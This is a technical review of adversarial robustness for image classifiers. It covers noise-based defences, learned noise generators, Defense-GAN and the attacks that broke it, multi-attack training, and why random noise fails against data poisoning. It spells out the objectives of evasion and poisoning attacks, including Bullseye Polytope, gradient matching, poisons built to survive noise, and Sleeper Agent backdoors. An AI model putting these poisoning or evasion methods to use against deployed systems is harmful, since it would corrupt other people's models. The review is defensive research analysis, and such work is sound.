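A defender can also optimise what the query attacker receives. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, leave the model unchanged and alter the probabilities it returns. They choose the altered output so as to

minimise ⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩, with a total change in the probabilities of at most 0.5

where f̃ is the attacker's objective calculated from the altered output. The lower this product, the less the direction visible to the attacker agrees with the direction that would help. The label with the highest probability always stays the same, so clean accuracy doesn't change. The same input always receives the same answer, so repeating a query and averaging gains the attacker nothing.

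With 1,000 queries per image, the ℓ∞ version of Square succeeded on 99% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images without a defence, 81% with Gaussian input noise and 31% with optimised outputs. Optimising the outputs did better than input noise against all six attacks. But the comparison favoured the optimised outputs in two ways. The input noise had a standard deviation of only 0.01, a fifth of the larger value in Qin and colleagues' tests. On ImageNet, the optimised outputs also changed the returned probabilities by an average total of 0.58, about five times the 0.11 from input noise. A stronger random method multiplies the scores by a random factor before the final probability calculation. It reduced Square's success rate to 47% and did slightly better than the optimised outputs against one of the other attacks.

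The reason for the improvement is also less clear than the name "gradient confusion" suggests. Along the path of the Square attack on CIFAR-10, the visible direction averaged only 25 to 28 degrees from the true one. A step 28 degrees off still makes 88% of the progress of a step in the true direction. At that angle, an attacker taking very small steps would misjudge about 16% of random trial directions. Errors can build up over many steps, but Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that the angles don't establish the cause.

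They also tested two adaptive attacks on an ImageNet model. The better one succeeded on 30% of images, compared with 34% for the unmodified Square attack on the same model, so the adaptations were a poor match for this defence. One averaged ten identical answers, which wasted nine queries, and the other was designed for different defences. An attack that uses only the predicted label would bypass the defence completely, because the label never changes, though such attacks usually need more queries. Random input noise can interfere with these attacks because it sometimes changes the label near a boundary.

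### Learning the scale of the noise

In parametric noise injection (PNI), each layer's values v become v + αη, where η is Gaussian noise and α is the learned scale. In ordinary training, α would tend to shrink, since noise makes the training data harder to fit. PNI uses adversarial training, in which keeping some noise can lower the loss. Learn2Perturb has a similar aim but alternates between updating the noise modules and updating the network.

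In Qin and colleagues' full comparison, PNI, which learns its noise scales, withstood all seven query attacks better than RSE, whose noise is fixed. But PNI was also adversarially trained, so the difference can't be attributed to the learned scales. The more informative comparison is with an adversarially trained network that had fixed input noise. That network did better than PNI against all seven attacks, with almost the same clean accuracy (87.4% against 87.2%). The two networks were adversarially trained by different procedures, so this doesn't prove that learning the scale is useless, but it gives no sign of a benefit.

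Query attacks are also the easier test for noise. Dhar and colleagues list PNI and Learn2Perturb among defences whose randomness doesn't depend on the input, and note that attackers have often broken such defences by averaging over the internal noise. Learning the noise scale α wouldn't obviously prevent this, since an attacker with full access knows α and can sample from the same distribution.

### Learning the shape of the noise

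Noise can also differ in shape, meaning how strongly it varies in different directions. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* measures how attacked images change the activations in one layer of a small trained network, and uses Gaussian noise with the same covariance as those changes. The covariance describes which activations tend to change together and by how much, so the noise is strongest in the directions in which the attack moves the activations. The researchers then froze the network up to the noisy layer and retrained the later layers on clean images with the noise switched on.

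To isolate the effect of shape, they compared three types of noise with the same average variance per activation. The first used the full covariance, the second kept each activation's variance but dropped the correlations, and the third was plain Gaussian noise with equal variance everywhere. The images came from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and the attack was AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with ε = 0.10:

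| Noisy layer | Full covariance | No correlations | Plain Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 49% | 56% | 50% |
| Second convolutional layer | 54% | 37% | 26% |

Shaping the noise doubled the accuracy under attack when the noise was added in the second layer. In the first layer, noise with a full covariance did no better than plain noise, and the best result overall came from noise without correlations. Choosing the right layer for plain noise gained 24 points, almost as much as shaping the noise in the second layer. Plain noise on the input pixels, with a standard deviation of 0.45, matched the shaped noise against weak and moderate attacks but did worse against strong ones.

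How well the shape transfers depends on the type of change. A covariance from any of three white-box attacks worked almost equally well against all three, but covariances from natural image changes didn't transfer as well. Against strong motion blur, noise shaped by motion blur gave 64% accuracy, compared with 29% for plain noise and 30% for no noise. Noise shaped by a different natural change usually gave little or no benefit. A defender would therefore need to know which natural changes to expect.

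The adversarial figures need caution because standard AutoPGD computes each gradient from a single noise draw. In Stalder and colleagues' experiment, averaging gradients over multiple draws removed about half of the gain from plain noise. Shaped noise could lose more or less, so an attack that averages might change the ranking.

### Noise followed by a filter

Stalder and colleagues add plain Gaussian noise to the image and then smooth it with a bilateral filter, which preserves edges by averaging each pixel with neighbours of similar colour. They argue that the two steps stop different attacks. Random noise tends to push an image out of a narrow region of errors but not out of a wide one. The filter makes the image more like a natural one, which works best when the errors lie far from natural images.

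Their experiment on the small CIFAR-10 network supports combining noise with the filter. Under the averaged attack, accuracy was 1.2% with the filter alone, 12.0% with noise alone, and 18.9% with noise followed by the filter. The combination's gain of 18.7 points exceeded the 12.8-point sum of the separate gains. Its clean accuracy was 67.9%, slightly below the 68.5% with noise alone and well below the undefended network's 74.5%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, noise alone did nearly as well as the combination.

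They then added noise and filtering to larger networks with adversarial training. For one network, trained with 20 million synthetic images, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 64.4% to 73.1%, or 70.9% when the attack averaged over the noise. Across the networks, the gain under averaging ranged from 1.6 to 6.5 points. Their largest network reached 74.3% under the standard attack, above the previous record of 73.7%, but only 73.0% under averaging. The previous record-holder was about twice as large and used no random noise to average over. Each network was run only once because training takes so much computation, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

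Stalder and colleagues suspect that some of the gain at larger budgets came from gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients unhelpful to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. They designed an attack that computes its changes on filtered images without the added noise. Under this attack, the unusually large gains at high budgets disappeared, though some improvement remained.

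### Training the network to handle the noise

*DIGN* also uses plain Gaussian noise and a bilateral filter, but it optimises how the network responds. Training has two stages. The first is TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images. The second stage freezes all the resulting weights and places a tiny trainable network, called an adapter, before each activation function. There is one adapter for each of 3,600 channels, and together they add about 6% to the number of weights. Training then adjusts only the adapters to minimise

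−log p(y | x, ξ₁) + 5 × KL( p(· | x, ξ₁) ‖ p(· | x′, ξ₂) )

Here p(· | x, ξ) is the prediction for x with noise ξ, y is the correct label and x′ is an attacked version of x. The first term rewards correct answers under noise. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises differences between the predictions for the clean and attacked images, each made with its own noise draw. The attack that produces x′ averages gradients over four noise draws. At prediction time, the model draws noise once, with σ = 0.1, and applies the filter 50 times.

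The CIFAR-10 tests isolate most of the components. In the rows with noise at prediction time, AutoAttack averaged gradients over 20 draws:

| Version | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| TRADES network without noise | 47.0% |
| TRADES network with noise | 39.0% |
| Adapters trained and tested without noise | 45.5% |
| Whole network and adapters trained together with noise | 46.0% |
| *DIGN* without the filter | 70.0% |
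| *DIGN* with the filter | 76.1% |
| *DIGN* with neither noise nor filter at prediction time | 37.4% |

The second row is the matched Gaussian baseline, which uses the same frozen network and the same noise. Training the adapters raised accuracy by 31 points, and the filter added another 6. Clean accuracy was 82.3%, almost the same as the original TRADES network's. If the figure holds up, this network beats the best result in Stalder and colleagues' comparison with a much smaller model and no synthetic training images.

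Without noise (last row), the adapted network was about 10 points less robust than the original. The adapters therefore haven't made the underlying network more robust, and the defence depends on fresh noise at every prediction.

Gradients from different draws help to explain this, but they also raise a doubt about the result. After adapter training, the average cosine similarity between them fell from 0.43 to 0.001, so they were almost perpendicular. Attacks may then fail because no single change to the image harms the prediction under most draws. The gradient of the expected loss would be only about 3% as long as a typical gradient from one draw, so small steps along it would achieve little. Alternatively, a harmful change may exist, but the attacker needs many more draws to find it. With gradients of similar length, the squared error of an average over K draws would be about 1,050/K times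 the squared length of the true average gradient. At K = 20, the error would be about seven times as long as that gradient. An attack with 100 steps makes 2,000 draws in total, so some of this error should cancel out, but the gradient also changes as the attack alters the image.

The tests with more draws don't settle whether the robustness is real. Without the filter, accuracy under PGD fell from 74.9% with 5 draws per step to 70.3% with 20 and 68.7% with 30, so the attack was still improving. With the filter, it fell only from 80.5% to 79.7% and levelled off after about 10 draws. Two other attacks gave similar results to AutoAttack. One, which computed its changes without the noise, left 75.8% accuracy, and a Square attack with 5,000 queries, each averaged over 20 answers, left 75.7%. This agreement suggests that the robustness is real. But a PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 reduced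 accuracy by only 0.1 points from its clean level, compared with 24 points for the TRADES network, and an attack with so little effect may have failed to find a useful direction. Averaging thousands of draws per step would help to distinguish the two explanations, as would testing the adapted network on adversarial examples computed on the original frozen one.

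## What do trained noise generators add to adversarial training?

Adversarial training normally finds the noise for each image by taking gradient steps on that image. A trained noise generator instead produces the noise in a single pass and can learn from the whole training set which noise is useful. The gains have been modest. In the most informative comparison, which measured worst-case accuracy over three types of attack, most of the improvement came from training the model to give consistent predictions, and this training also worked with random noise.

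### Generators that attack the classifier

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. Usually a generator makes artificial images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, replaced the discriminator with the classifier they wanted to protect. Their generator G receives the gradient Δ of the correct label's probability with respect to the image, and turns it into a perturbation. It learns to minimise

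F(x + G(Δ))_y + c · ‖G(Δ)‖₂²

where F(·)_y is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y. The first term rewards noise that fools the classifier, and the second keeps the noise small. If c is too low, the generator produces enormous noise, and if c is too high, it produces none, so Lee and colleagues had to search for a suitable value. The classifier minimises its average loss on the original and perturbed images:

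½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + G(Δ), y)

The two networks take turns, with one training step each.

The fast gradient method adds noise of the same size to every image. The generator can add more noise to images that are harder to misclassify, and it can learn patterns that a single linear step misses. When the noise was small, the generator's noise caused more errors in a fixed, undefended classifier than fast gradient noise of the same size.

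Lee and colleagues measured clean accuracy on a small convolutional network, which they trained 50 times with each method:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.5% | 44.3% |
| Random noise | 77.6% | 44.4% |
| Fast gradient noise (ℓ∞) | 78.1% | 45.2% |
| Fast gradient noise (ℓ2) | 78.0% | 45.7% |
| Generator | 80.3% | 50.4% |

CIFAR-100 has images like those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. Random noise raised accuracy by only 0.1 points, about the standard error of the difference, even though Lee and colleagues tuned each method's settings on validation images. The generator raised it by 2.9 and 6.1 points. But the network was deliberately small and used no batch normalisation or weight decay, two common aids to training, so a stronger network might gain less.

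The evidence for robustness is weaker. Lee and colleagues found that their network resisted attacks better than one trained on fast gradient noise, but they tested it only with one-step attacks, not with PGD. The generator may also have lagged behind the classifier. Lee and colleagues argue that the generator stays close to its best response if the classifier changes slowly, but they set the generator's learning rate to a thousandth of the classifier's.

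Training with the generator also took three to four times as long as training with fast gradient noise. That would be enough time for PGD training with at least five steps per image.

Later generators differ in their inputs and outputs. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) describes an attacker network that receives the image, with or without its gradient. The aim is to produce more diverse attacks, since repeated gradient steps tend to find similar ones. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), the generator receives the image and its label and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel. The perturbation is sampled from the resulting Gaussian distribution, so the classifier trains on random noise around an optimised mean.

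### Learning noise without a generator

Gradient descent can also adjust the noise directly. In *Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training improves Adversarial Robustness*, Panda and Roy (2019) multiplied each image in a batch of 64 by a different noise template of the same size as the image. They started the templates at random values between 0.8 and 1, then adjusted them along with the network's weights to lower the loss. Every batch used the same 64 templates, so training could not fit a template to any one image. At prediction time, they multiplied each image by the average template, so the finished defence contains no randomness.

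The templates alone gave almost no protection when the attacker had full access. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was below 5% under 20-step PGD with ε = 8/255. Adding the templates to PGD adversarial training raised this accuracy from 57.3% to 59.2%, and the CIFAR-100 figure from 50.4% to 53.0%. The main experiments didn't test templates that stay random, so we can't tell from them how much of this small gain came from learning.

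### Defense-GAN and how it failed

A generator can also try to remove an attacker's noise. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a GAN on clean images, so that its generator turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic image G(z). Before classifying an input x, the defence searches for

z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖₂²

and gives the classifier G(z*) instead of x. The search takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting points. The idea is that the generator can reproduce the digit or garment in the picture but not the attacker's changes. Unlike Lee and colleagues' method, this one needs no adversarial examples in training and works with an existing classifier.

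In the first results, four MNIST classifiers had between 92% and 99% accuracy under three white-box attacks. Samangouei and colleagues argued that the defence was hard to attack because an attacker would have to trace the gradient back through all 200 steps of the search.

Their own results suggest gradient masking, however. Under the fast gradient method with ε = 0.3, one MNIST classifier scored 98.8% when the attacker had full access and 91% to 93% when the attacker computed the changes on a substitute model. On Fashion-MNIST, the corresponding figures were 87.9% and 48% to 59%. The full-access attack was weaker on both datasets, although an attacker with full access should do at least as well because they could also use the substitute.

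Later attacks confirmed this. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced the search with an approximation that has a usable gradient, and reduced accuracy on MNIST from the claimed 96% to 55%. A later version of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) then reported reducing it to 3%, or to 5% with the settings that Samangouei and colleagues had recommended.

Jalal and colleagues searched for a generator input z whose image G(z) was close to the real one but received the wrong label. The defence barely changes such an image, because the generator can already produce it. They also averaged the loss over small random changes to G(z), which helps the attack work even when the defence's search is inexact. By their formula, the attack's ℓ2 size could be up to about 4.0. This is a large change for MNIST, but the fast gradient attacks in the original tests could reach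 8.4.

Jalal and colleagues also used the generator to train a more robust classifier. At each training step, they searched for a pair z and z′ that gave similar images but very different predictions, then trained the classifier to reduce the difference in predictions. Searching over z involves far fewer dimensions than searching over pixels. Combined with ordinary adversarial training, the method reached 96.3% robust accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, compared with 91.9% for TRADES. It depends on a generator that can reproduce the data closely, which is much easier for handwritten digits than for varied photographs.

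### A citation about a different kind of noise

*Learning to Generate Realistic Noisy Images via Pixel-level Noise-aware Adversarial Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes a GAN trained to imitate the noise of real cameras. Collecting pairs of noisy and clean photographs is expensive, and the GAN's artificial pairs provide more training data for networks that remove noise. In their review of earlier work on optimised noise, Liu and colleagues wrongly cite the paper as an example of using GANs to make adversarial perturbations.

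Their discriminator scores how realistic the noise looks at each pixel, and no classifier is under attack. "Adversarial training" in the title means the contest between the generator and the discriminator. The Generative Adversarial Trainer would have been a suitable citation for Liu and colleagues' statement.

### The Meta Noise Generator

Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, wanted one model to resist three types of attack, because adversarial training against one type often leaves a model open to others. On CIFAR-10, the attacks could change an image by up to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, 128/255 in the ℓ2 norm or 2000/255 in the ℓ1 norm. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all values, so its limit allows a total of 2,000 brightness steps, enough to move about eight of the image's 3,072 values across their full range.

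Attacking each image under all three norms is slow. Madaan and colleagues therefore choose one norm at random for each batch. They also add a generator g with weights φ, which receives the image x and random numbers z and produces a noisy image

x_noisy = x + g(x, z), brought back into the budget for the chosen norm

Each round of training has three updates.

1. **Trial step.** The classifier takes a temporary training step on the noisy images, which gives trial weights θ̂ = θ − α ∇_θ L(θ, x_noisy, y), where α is the step size.
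2. **Generator step.** The generator's weights φ change so as to lower L(θ̂, x_adv, y), the trial classifier's loss on adversarial examples. This is possible because θ̂ depends on the noisy images and therefore on φ.
3. **Real step.** The classifier returns to its original weights θ and takes a step to lower L(θ, x_adv, y) + β × C, where C is the consistency loss and β is its weight.

The generator step is the meta-learning part. For a small α, the trial classifier's loss on adversarial examples is approximately

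L(θ, x_adv, y) − α ∇_θ L(θ, x_adv, y) · ∇_θ L(θ, x_noisy, y)

The generator can only affect the training gradient from its own noise, so it learns noise that makes this gradient point in the same direction as the gradient from adversarial examples. The noise therefore doesn't need to resemble an attack or fool the classifier. The gradient matching attack shapes poisons in a similar way, but to teach the model an error.

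The consistency loss compares the classifier's predicted probabilities for the clean, adversarial and noisy versions of an image. If M is the average of the three predictions, then

C = ⅓ [ KL(p_clean ‖ M) + KL(p_adv ‖ M) + KL(p_noisy ‖ M) ]

This is zero when all three predictions are the same. Madaan and colleagues set β to 12.

The real step uses the noisy images only in this consistency loss. But the generator learns to make noise that helps when the classifier trains on noisy images with their correct labels, which happens only in the trial step. This mismatch may limit how much the learned noise helps.

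The generator has four convolutional layers and is used only during training. The trained classifier is an ordinary network without randomness, so an attacker has no noise to average over and standard attacks are a fair test of its robustness.

### How much does learning the noise contribute?

Madaan and colleagues tested the components separately. For the second row below, they replaced the generator's output with Gaussian noise. "Worst case" is the share of images the model classifies correctly under every attack, and "average" is the mean accuracy over the three norms. SVHN is a dataset of house number photographs.

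| Version | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 worst case | CIFAR-10 average | SVHN clean | SVHN worst case | SVHN average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of attack only | 86.6% | 35.0% | 54.6% | 92.3% | 26.2% | 51.0% |
| With consistency loss and random noise | 80.3% | 40.6% | 55.4% | 92.2% | 31.1% | 53.5% |
| With consistency loss and learned noise | 81.7% | 41.4% | 57.2% | 92.6% | 34.2% | 57.4% |

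On CIFAR-10, the consistency loss with random noise raised worst-case accuracy by 5.6 points, and learning the noise added another 0.8. On SVHN, the gains were 4.9 and 3.1 points. Most of the improvement on both datasets therefore came without learning any noise. Each result is an average of only three runs, so the 0.8-point gain, which is about twice its standard error, could be due to chance. The 3.1-point gain on SVHN is about three times its standard error, so it's more likely to be real.

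Learning the noise mattered more for average accuracy, adding 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.9 on SVHN, more than the consistency loss with random noise had added on either dataset. This was because the learned noise helped most against ℓ1 attacks, while ℓ∞ attacks determined the worst case. On CIFAR-10, ℓ1 accuracy rose by 3.2 points and ℓ∞ accuracy by 0.8. The final model's worst-case accuracy equalled its ℓ∞ accuracy, so almost every image it classified correctly under ℓ∞ attacks was also classified correctly under the others. Better ℓ1 accuracy therefore couldn't raise the worst case.

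The ℓ1 results also had the weakest tests. Madaan and colleagues used AutoAttack for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 but not for ℓ1. One of their ℓ1 attacks did not lower the accuracy of a network trained against ℓ1 noise, which scored 93.9% under attack and 93.3% on clean images. The same attack did work on the final model, but a stronger one might reduce the gain from learning.

The comparison leaves out a version that applies the consistency loss only to clean and adversarial images, so it doesn't show how much of the 5.6-point gain comes from that loss and how much from the random noise. Other evidence suggests the gain comes from the consistency loss, since increasing its weight β raised worst-case accuracy by about 5 points on every dataset. The increase also lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points.

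The random noise may also have been a poor choice. Its standard deviation was 1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. If Madaan and colleagues limited it to the ℓ∞ budget as they did the learned noise, over 97% of its values would have been exactly +8/255 or −8/255, making it almost the same as Bernoulli noise at the largest permitted size. They report no results for random noise that was smaller or from a different distribution, and tuning it might have closed some of the gap.

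### Comparison with other ways to train against several attacks

The main comparison includes three methods that attack every image under all three norms. One trains on the average loss and a second on the largest. The third, Multi Steepest Descent (MSD; Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020), combines the norms in a single attack, choosing at each step the norm that raises the loss most. The table gives worst-case accuracy, with training time in hours in brackets. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet.

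| Training method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks only | 25.6% (4.5) | 8.1% (6.2) | 29.4% (4.3) |
| Average over three norms | 34.1% (16.9) | 20.4% (24.1) | 23.6% (26.8) |
| Largest loss over three norms | 39.7% (16.3) | 28.8% (22.7) | 29.8% (24.4) |
| MSD | 42.7% (16.7) | 34.1% (23.7) | 29.4% (25.2) |
| Meta Noise Generator | 41.4% (8.4) | 34.2% (11.9) | 28.1% (13.2) |

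The Meta Noise Generator had higher average accuracy than every other method on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 57.2%, and the next best method averaged 54.1%. It had no clear lead in worst-case accuracy on any dataset. MSD was 1.3 points better on CIFAR-10 and level with the generator on SVHN, though the generator's clean accuracy on SVHN was much higher, at 92.6% against 81.8%. On Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training had better worst-case accuracy than the generator and took a third of the time.

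Training with learned noise also took about half as long as the methods that use all three norms, because it chooses one attack per batch. On CIFAR-10, choosing one attack per batch took 5.5 hours without noise, and the noise added to that time, bringing it to 6.8 hours when random and 8.4 when learned. The random version scored 40.6%, slightly better than training on the largest loss, which took more than twice as long.

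The choice of objective also matters. Adversarial Noise Training, which learns noise to protect against natural image corruptions, scored 0.0% in the worst case on CIFAR-10.

Extra data helped more than learned noise did. When Madaan and colleagues added robust self-training, which uses extra unlabelled images, worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 41.4% to 47.2%. Clean accuracy rose from 81.7% to 88.7%, close to the 86.8% of ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training, but training took 78.5 hours. It is unclear how much clean accuracy is lost without the extra data, because a more detailed table gives the original model's clean accuracy as 84.9% rather than 81.7%.

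### Recent results on several attacks

Defending against several attacks at once is still difficult. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and found that their worst-case accuracy over several norms was on average 23.5 points lower than their accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks alone. For models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ1 attacks consistently did the most damage. Madaan and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network shows the same pattern, with 44.9% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 26.2% under ℓ1.

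*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) extends training to 21 attacks, including "semantic" ones, which change an image's meaning-related features instead of bounding each pixel's change. The researchers briefly trained an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 model on one attack at a time and measured how its robustness to the others changed. Training on norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most semantic ones, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-bounded ones. Choosing attacks uniformly at random, as Madaan and colleagues do, could therefore work less well as the set of attacks grows.

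Recent gains have mostly come from changes to the weights or the architecture. *S2O* (2026) takes an existing method for several norms and adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights. It reports the best worst-case accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 for a small ResNet, at two sets of budgets. Both sets include an ℓ1 budget of 12, while Madaan and colleagues used 7.8, so the results aren't directly comparable.

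*Generalist++* (2025) also uses meta-learning, but only for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Its table gives a "union" accuracy of 55.7% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. This figure is the mean of the model's accuracies under ℓ∞ attacks (46.2%) and ℓ2 attacks (65.1%), so it should be compared with other averages. It can't be worst-case accuracy, which counts only the images classified correctly under both attacks and so can't exceed 46.2% for this model.

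*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) compares its method more directly with MSD. The method takes several expert networks from a curve through the space of possible weights and learns which to use for each input. Its worst-case accuracy over the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms was 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.2% for MSD. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it was 39.7%, compared with 35.8%. Both leads over MSD are larger than any that the Meta Noise Generator achieved in the worst case.

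## Why has random noise been found ineffective against poisoned data?

The finding comes from a single experiment. Geiping and colleagues added random noise to poisoned training images as a "sanity check", and the attack still succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. Liu and colleagues later cited this work as showing that small random noise harms accuracy without stopping poisons. The result probably holds when, as in that experiment, the victim retrains only the last layer of a network. It doesn't carry over to training from scratch, where larger random noise has stopped a different attack.

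### The experiment

Geiping and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer from random weights. The attacker knew the frozen network and used the Bullseye Polytope attack to alter 500 of the 50,000 training images, changing each pixel value by up to 16 brightness steps. The defender changed each pixel value by exactly 16 steps, up or down at random, which matched the largest change the attacker was allowed to make.

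| Defence | Poison success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% |
| Random noise, ±16 | 90% | 90.45% |
| Deep k-NN (filter) | 75% | 91.94% |
| Activation clustering (filter) | 0% | 91.34% |
| Spectral signatures (filter) | 0% | 92.09% |
| Gradient noise (DP-SGD), level 0.001 | 100% | 91.26% |
| Gradient noise (DP-SGD), level 0.01 | 85% | 69.78% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 8 | 5% | 77.80% |
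| Adversarial training, ε = 16 | 5% | 58.98% |

The drop from 20 successes to 18 could easily be chance (p = 0.49 on Fisher's exact test). Eighteen successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate from 68% to 99%, so this noise doesn't stop the attack, but it might weaken it somewhat.

Adversarial training with noise of the same maximum size stopped 19 of the 20 attacks but lowered clean accuracy by 33 points. Even at half the size, it lowered clean accuracy by 14 points, and it took 42 minutes instead of 8.5. Optimised noise was therefore much more effective than random noise here, but few defenders would accept the loss of accuracy.

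The random noise also had less chance to do well than the other methods, because Geiping and colleagues tried only one strength of it. They tried several strengths of gradient noise, adversarial training and their own defence, which trains on simulated poisons. At its mildest setting, their defence also let through 90% of the attacks.

Filters look for poisons and remove or relabel them. They had an advantage because Bullseye Polytope gathers the poisons around one point in the network's feature space, which makes them easy to spot, and because Geiping and colleagues set the filters up with the number of poisons. Filters do much worse against gradient matching, which leaves no such cluster. In *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), gradient matching succeeded in 95% of trials against spectral signatures and 90% against Deep k-NN when the victim trained from scratch. The table's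 ranking therefore applies to Bullseye Polytope and can't be assumed for other attacks.

### How feature collision works

Let φ(x) be the features that the frozen layers compute for an image x. The attack by Shafahi and colleagues starts from a base image b, which already has the label the attacker wants, and searches for

p = the image x that minimises ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖₂² + β‖x − b‖₂²

where t is the target. The first term moves the poison's features towards the target's, and the second keeps the poison looking like b. A larger β makes the change less visible.

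Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, use k poisons and put the target at their centre. For a known network, the attacker minimises

‖φ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ φ(pⱼ)‖₂² / ‖φ(t)‖₂²

while keeping every change within the budget ε. An attacker who doesn't know the network averages this quantity over several surrogate models.

The centre matters because the last layer is linear. It scores the attacker's label against another label as w·φ(x) + c, so if φ(t) is the average of the poisons' features, the target's score is the average of the poisons' scores. The poisons carry the attacker's label, so training raises their scores and the target's score with them. An earlier attack, Convex Polytope, only required the target to lie somewhere among the poisons, which tended to leave it near the edge. A target at the centre can stay among the poisons even if their features shift a little.

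### How gradient matching works

When the victim trains every layer, the features change during training and the collision may disappear. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, therefore match gradients instead. The attacker trains a surrogate model with weights θ, holds those weights fixed, and chooses the poisons' changes δᵢ to minimise

1 − cos( ∇_θ L(θ, t, y_adv), Σᵢ ∇_θ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) )

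The first gradient is the one that training on the target with the attacker's label y_adv would produce. The second is the sum of the gradients from the poisons with their correct labels yᵢ. The cosine compares only the gradients' directions, because their sizes vary greatly over training.

If the victim takes a small step of size α along a training gradient g, the loss on the attacker's label changes by approximately

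−α g · ∇_θ L(θ, t, y_adv)

The loss falls whenever the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart, so ordinary training gradually teaches the model the wrong label. The attacker optimises this alignment for only one set of weights, so the attack depends on the alignment persisting as the weights change. In one poisoned training run, the average alignment stayed positive throughout.

Success rates vary greatly between attacks when the victim trains from scratch. On a ResNet-18 with 1% of the data poisoned at ε = 16, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of runs, the Bullseye objective in 3.75% and the original feature collision objective in 1.25%. Bullseye Polytope, the attack against which random noise was found ineffective, therefore hardly worked in this setting even without a defence. But the Bullseye objective succeeded in 78.75% of runs on a six-layer network at ε = 32, and Aghakhani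 and colleagues report a 44% success rate from scratch on Tiny-ImageNet, 12 points higher than gradient matching.

### Attackers prepare for random changes

Random flips and crops of training images, a common form of data augmentation, often made early poisons fail. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) ran 100 trials per attack and found that flips and crops reduced the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51%, and that of Convex Polytope from 88% to 19%.

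Attackers responded by applying random flips and crops while crafting the poisons. In *Witches' Brew*, augmentation by the victim cut gradient matching's success rate from 100% to 32.5%, and crafting the poisons with augmentation raised it to 91.25%. Geiping and colleagues also crafted their Bullseye poisons with augmentation for the random-noise experiment.

Being built to withstand augmentation may have helped the poisons survive noise too. The random crops involve interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels, so a poison that survives them can't depend too heavily on the exact value of any one pixel. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues' gradient matching poisons were also built to withstand augmentation, and strong random noise stopped nearly all of them.

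An attacker can also try to craft poisons that survive random noise by averaging over a sample of noise patterns, as in expectation over transformation. Liu and colleagues argue that adapting to the noise is impractical because Bernoulli noise on p pixels has 2^p possible patterns, but an attacker doesn't need to try them all. When they added random Bernoulli noise while crafting Sleeper Agent backdoors, the poisons' success rate against their combined friendly and random noise rose from 21.5% to 31.1%. Both figures have standard errors of about 9 percentage points, so the test doesn't show whether the adaptation helped.

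### Small noise averages out

For small noise ξ, the features of a noisy poison are approximately

φ(p + ξ) ≈ φ(p) + Jξ

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. The noise has mean zero, so Jξ averages to zero over many draws, while the attacker's change to the image stays the same at every pass.

If the defender draws new noise for each poison in every epoch (pass through the data), 500 poisons over 40 epochs give 20,000 draws. If the poisons respond to noise about equally strongly, averaging shrinks the noise's effect by a factor of √20,000, or about 141. Noise of 16 brightness steps then shifts the average features about as much as a single draw of 0.11 steps would. Geiping and colleagues don't say whether they drew new noise in every epoch. If they drew it once per image, the factor would be √500, or about 22, and the remaining effect would match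 a single draw of 0.7 steps.

This argument applies especially well to Bullseye Polytope, because the target's score depends on the average of the poisons' features. Noise scatters the poisons' features around that average without moving it much. Even a single draw of noise has a limited effect, since on a CIFAR-10 image it moves a typical linear score about 1/44 as much as an attacker's change of the same size.

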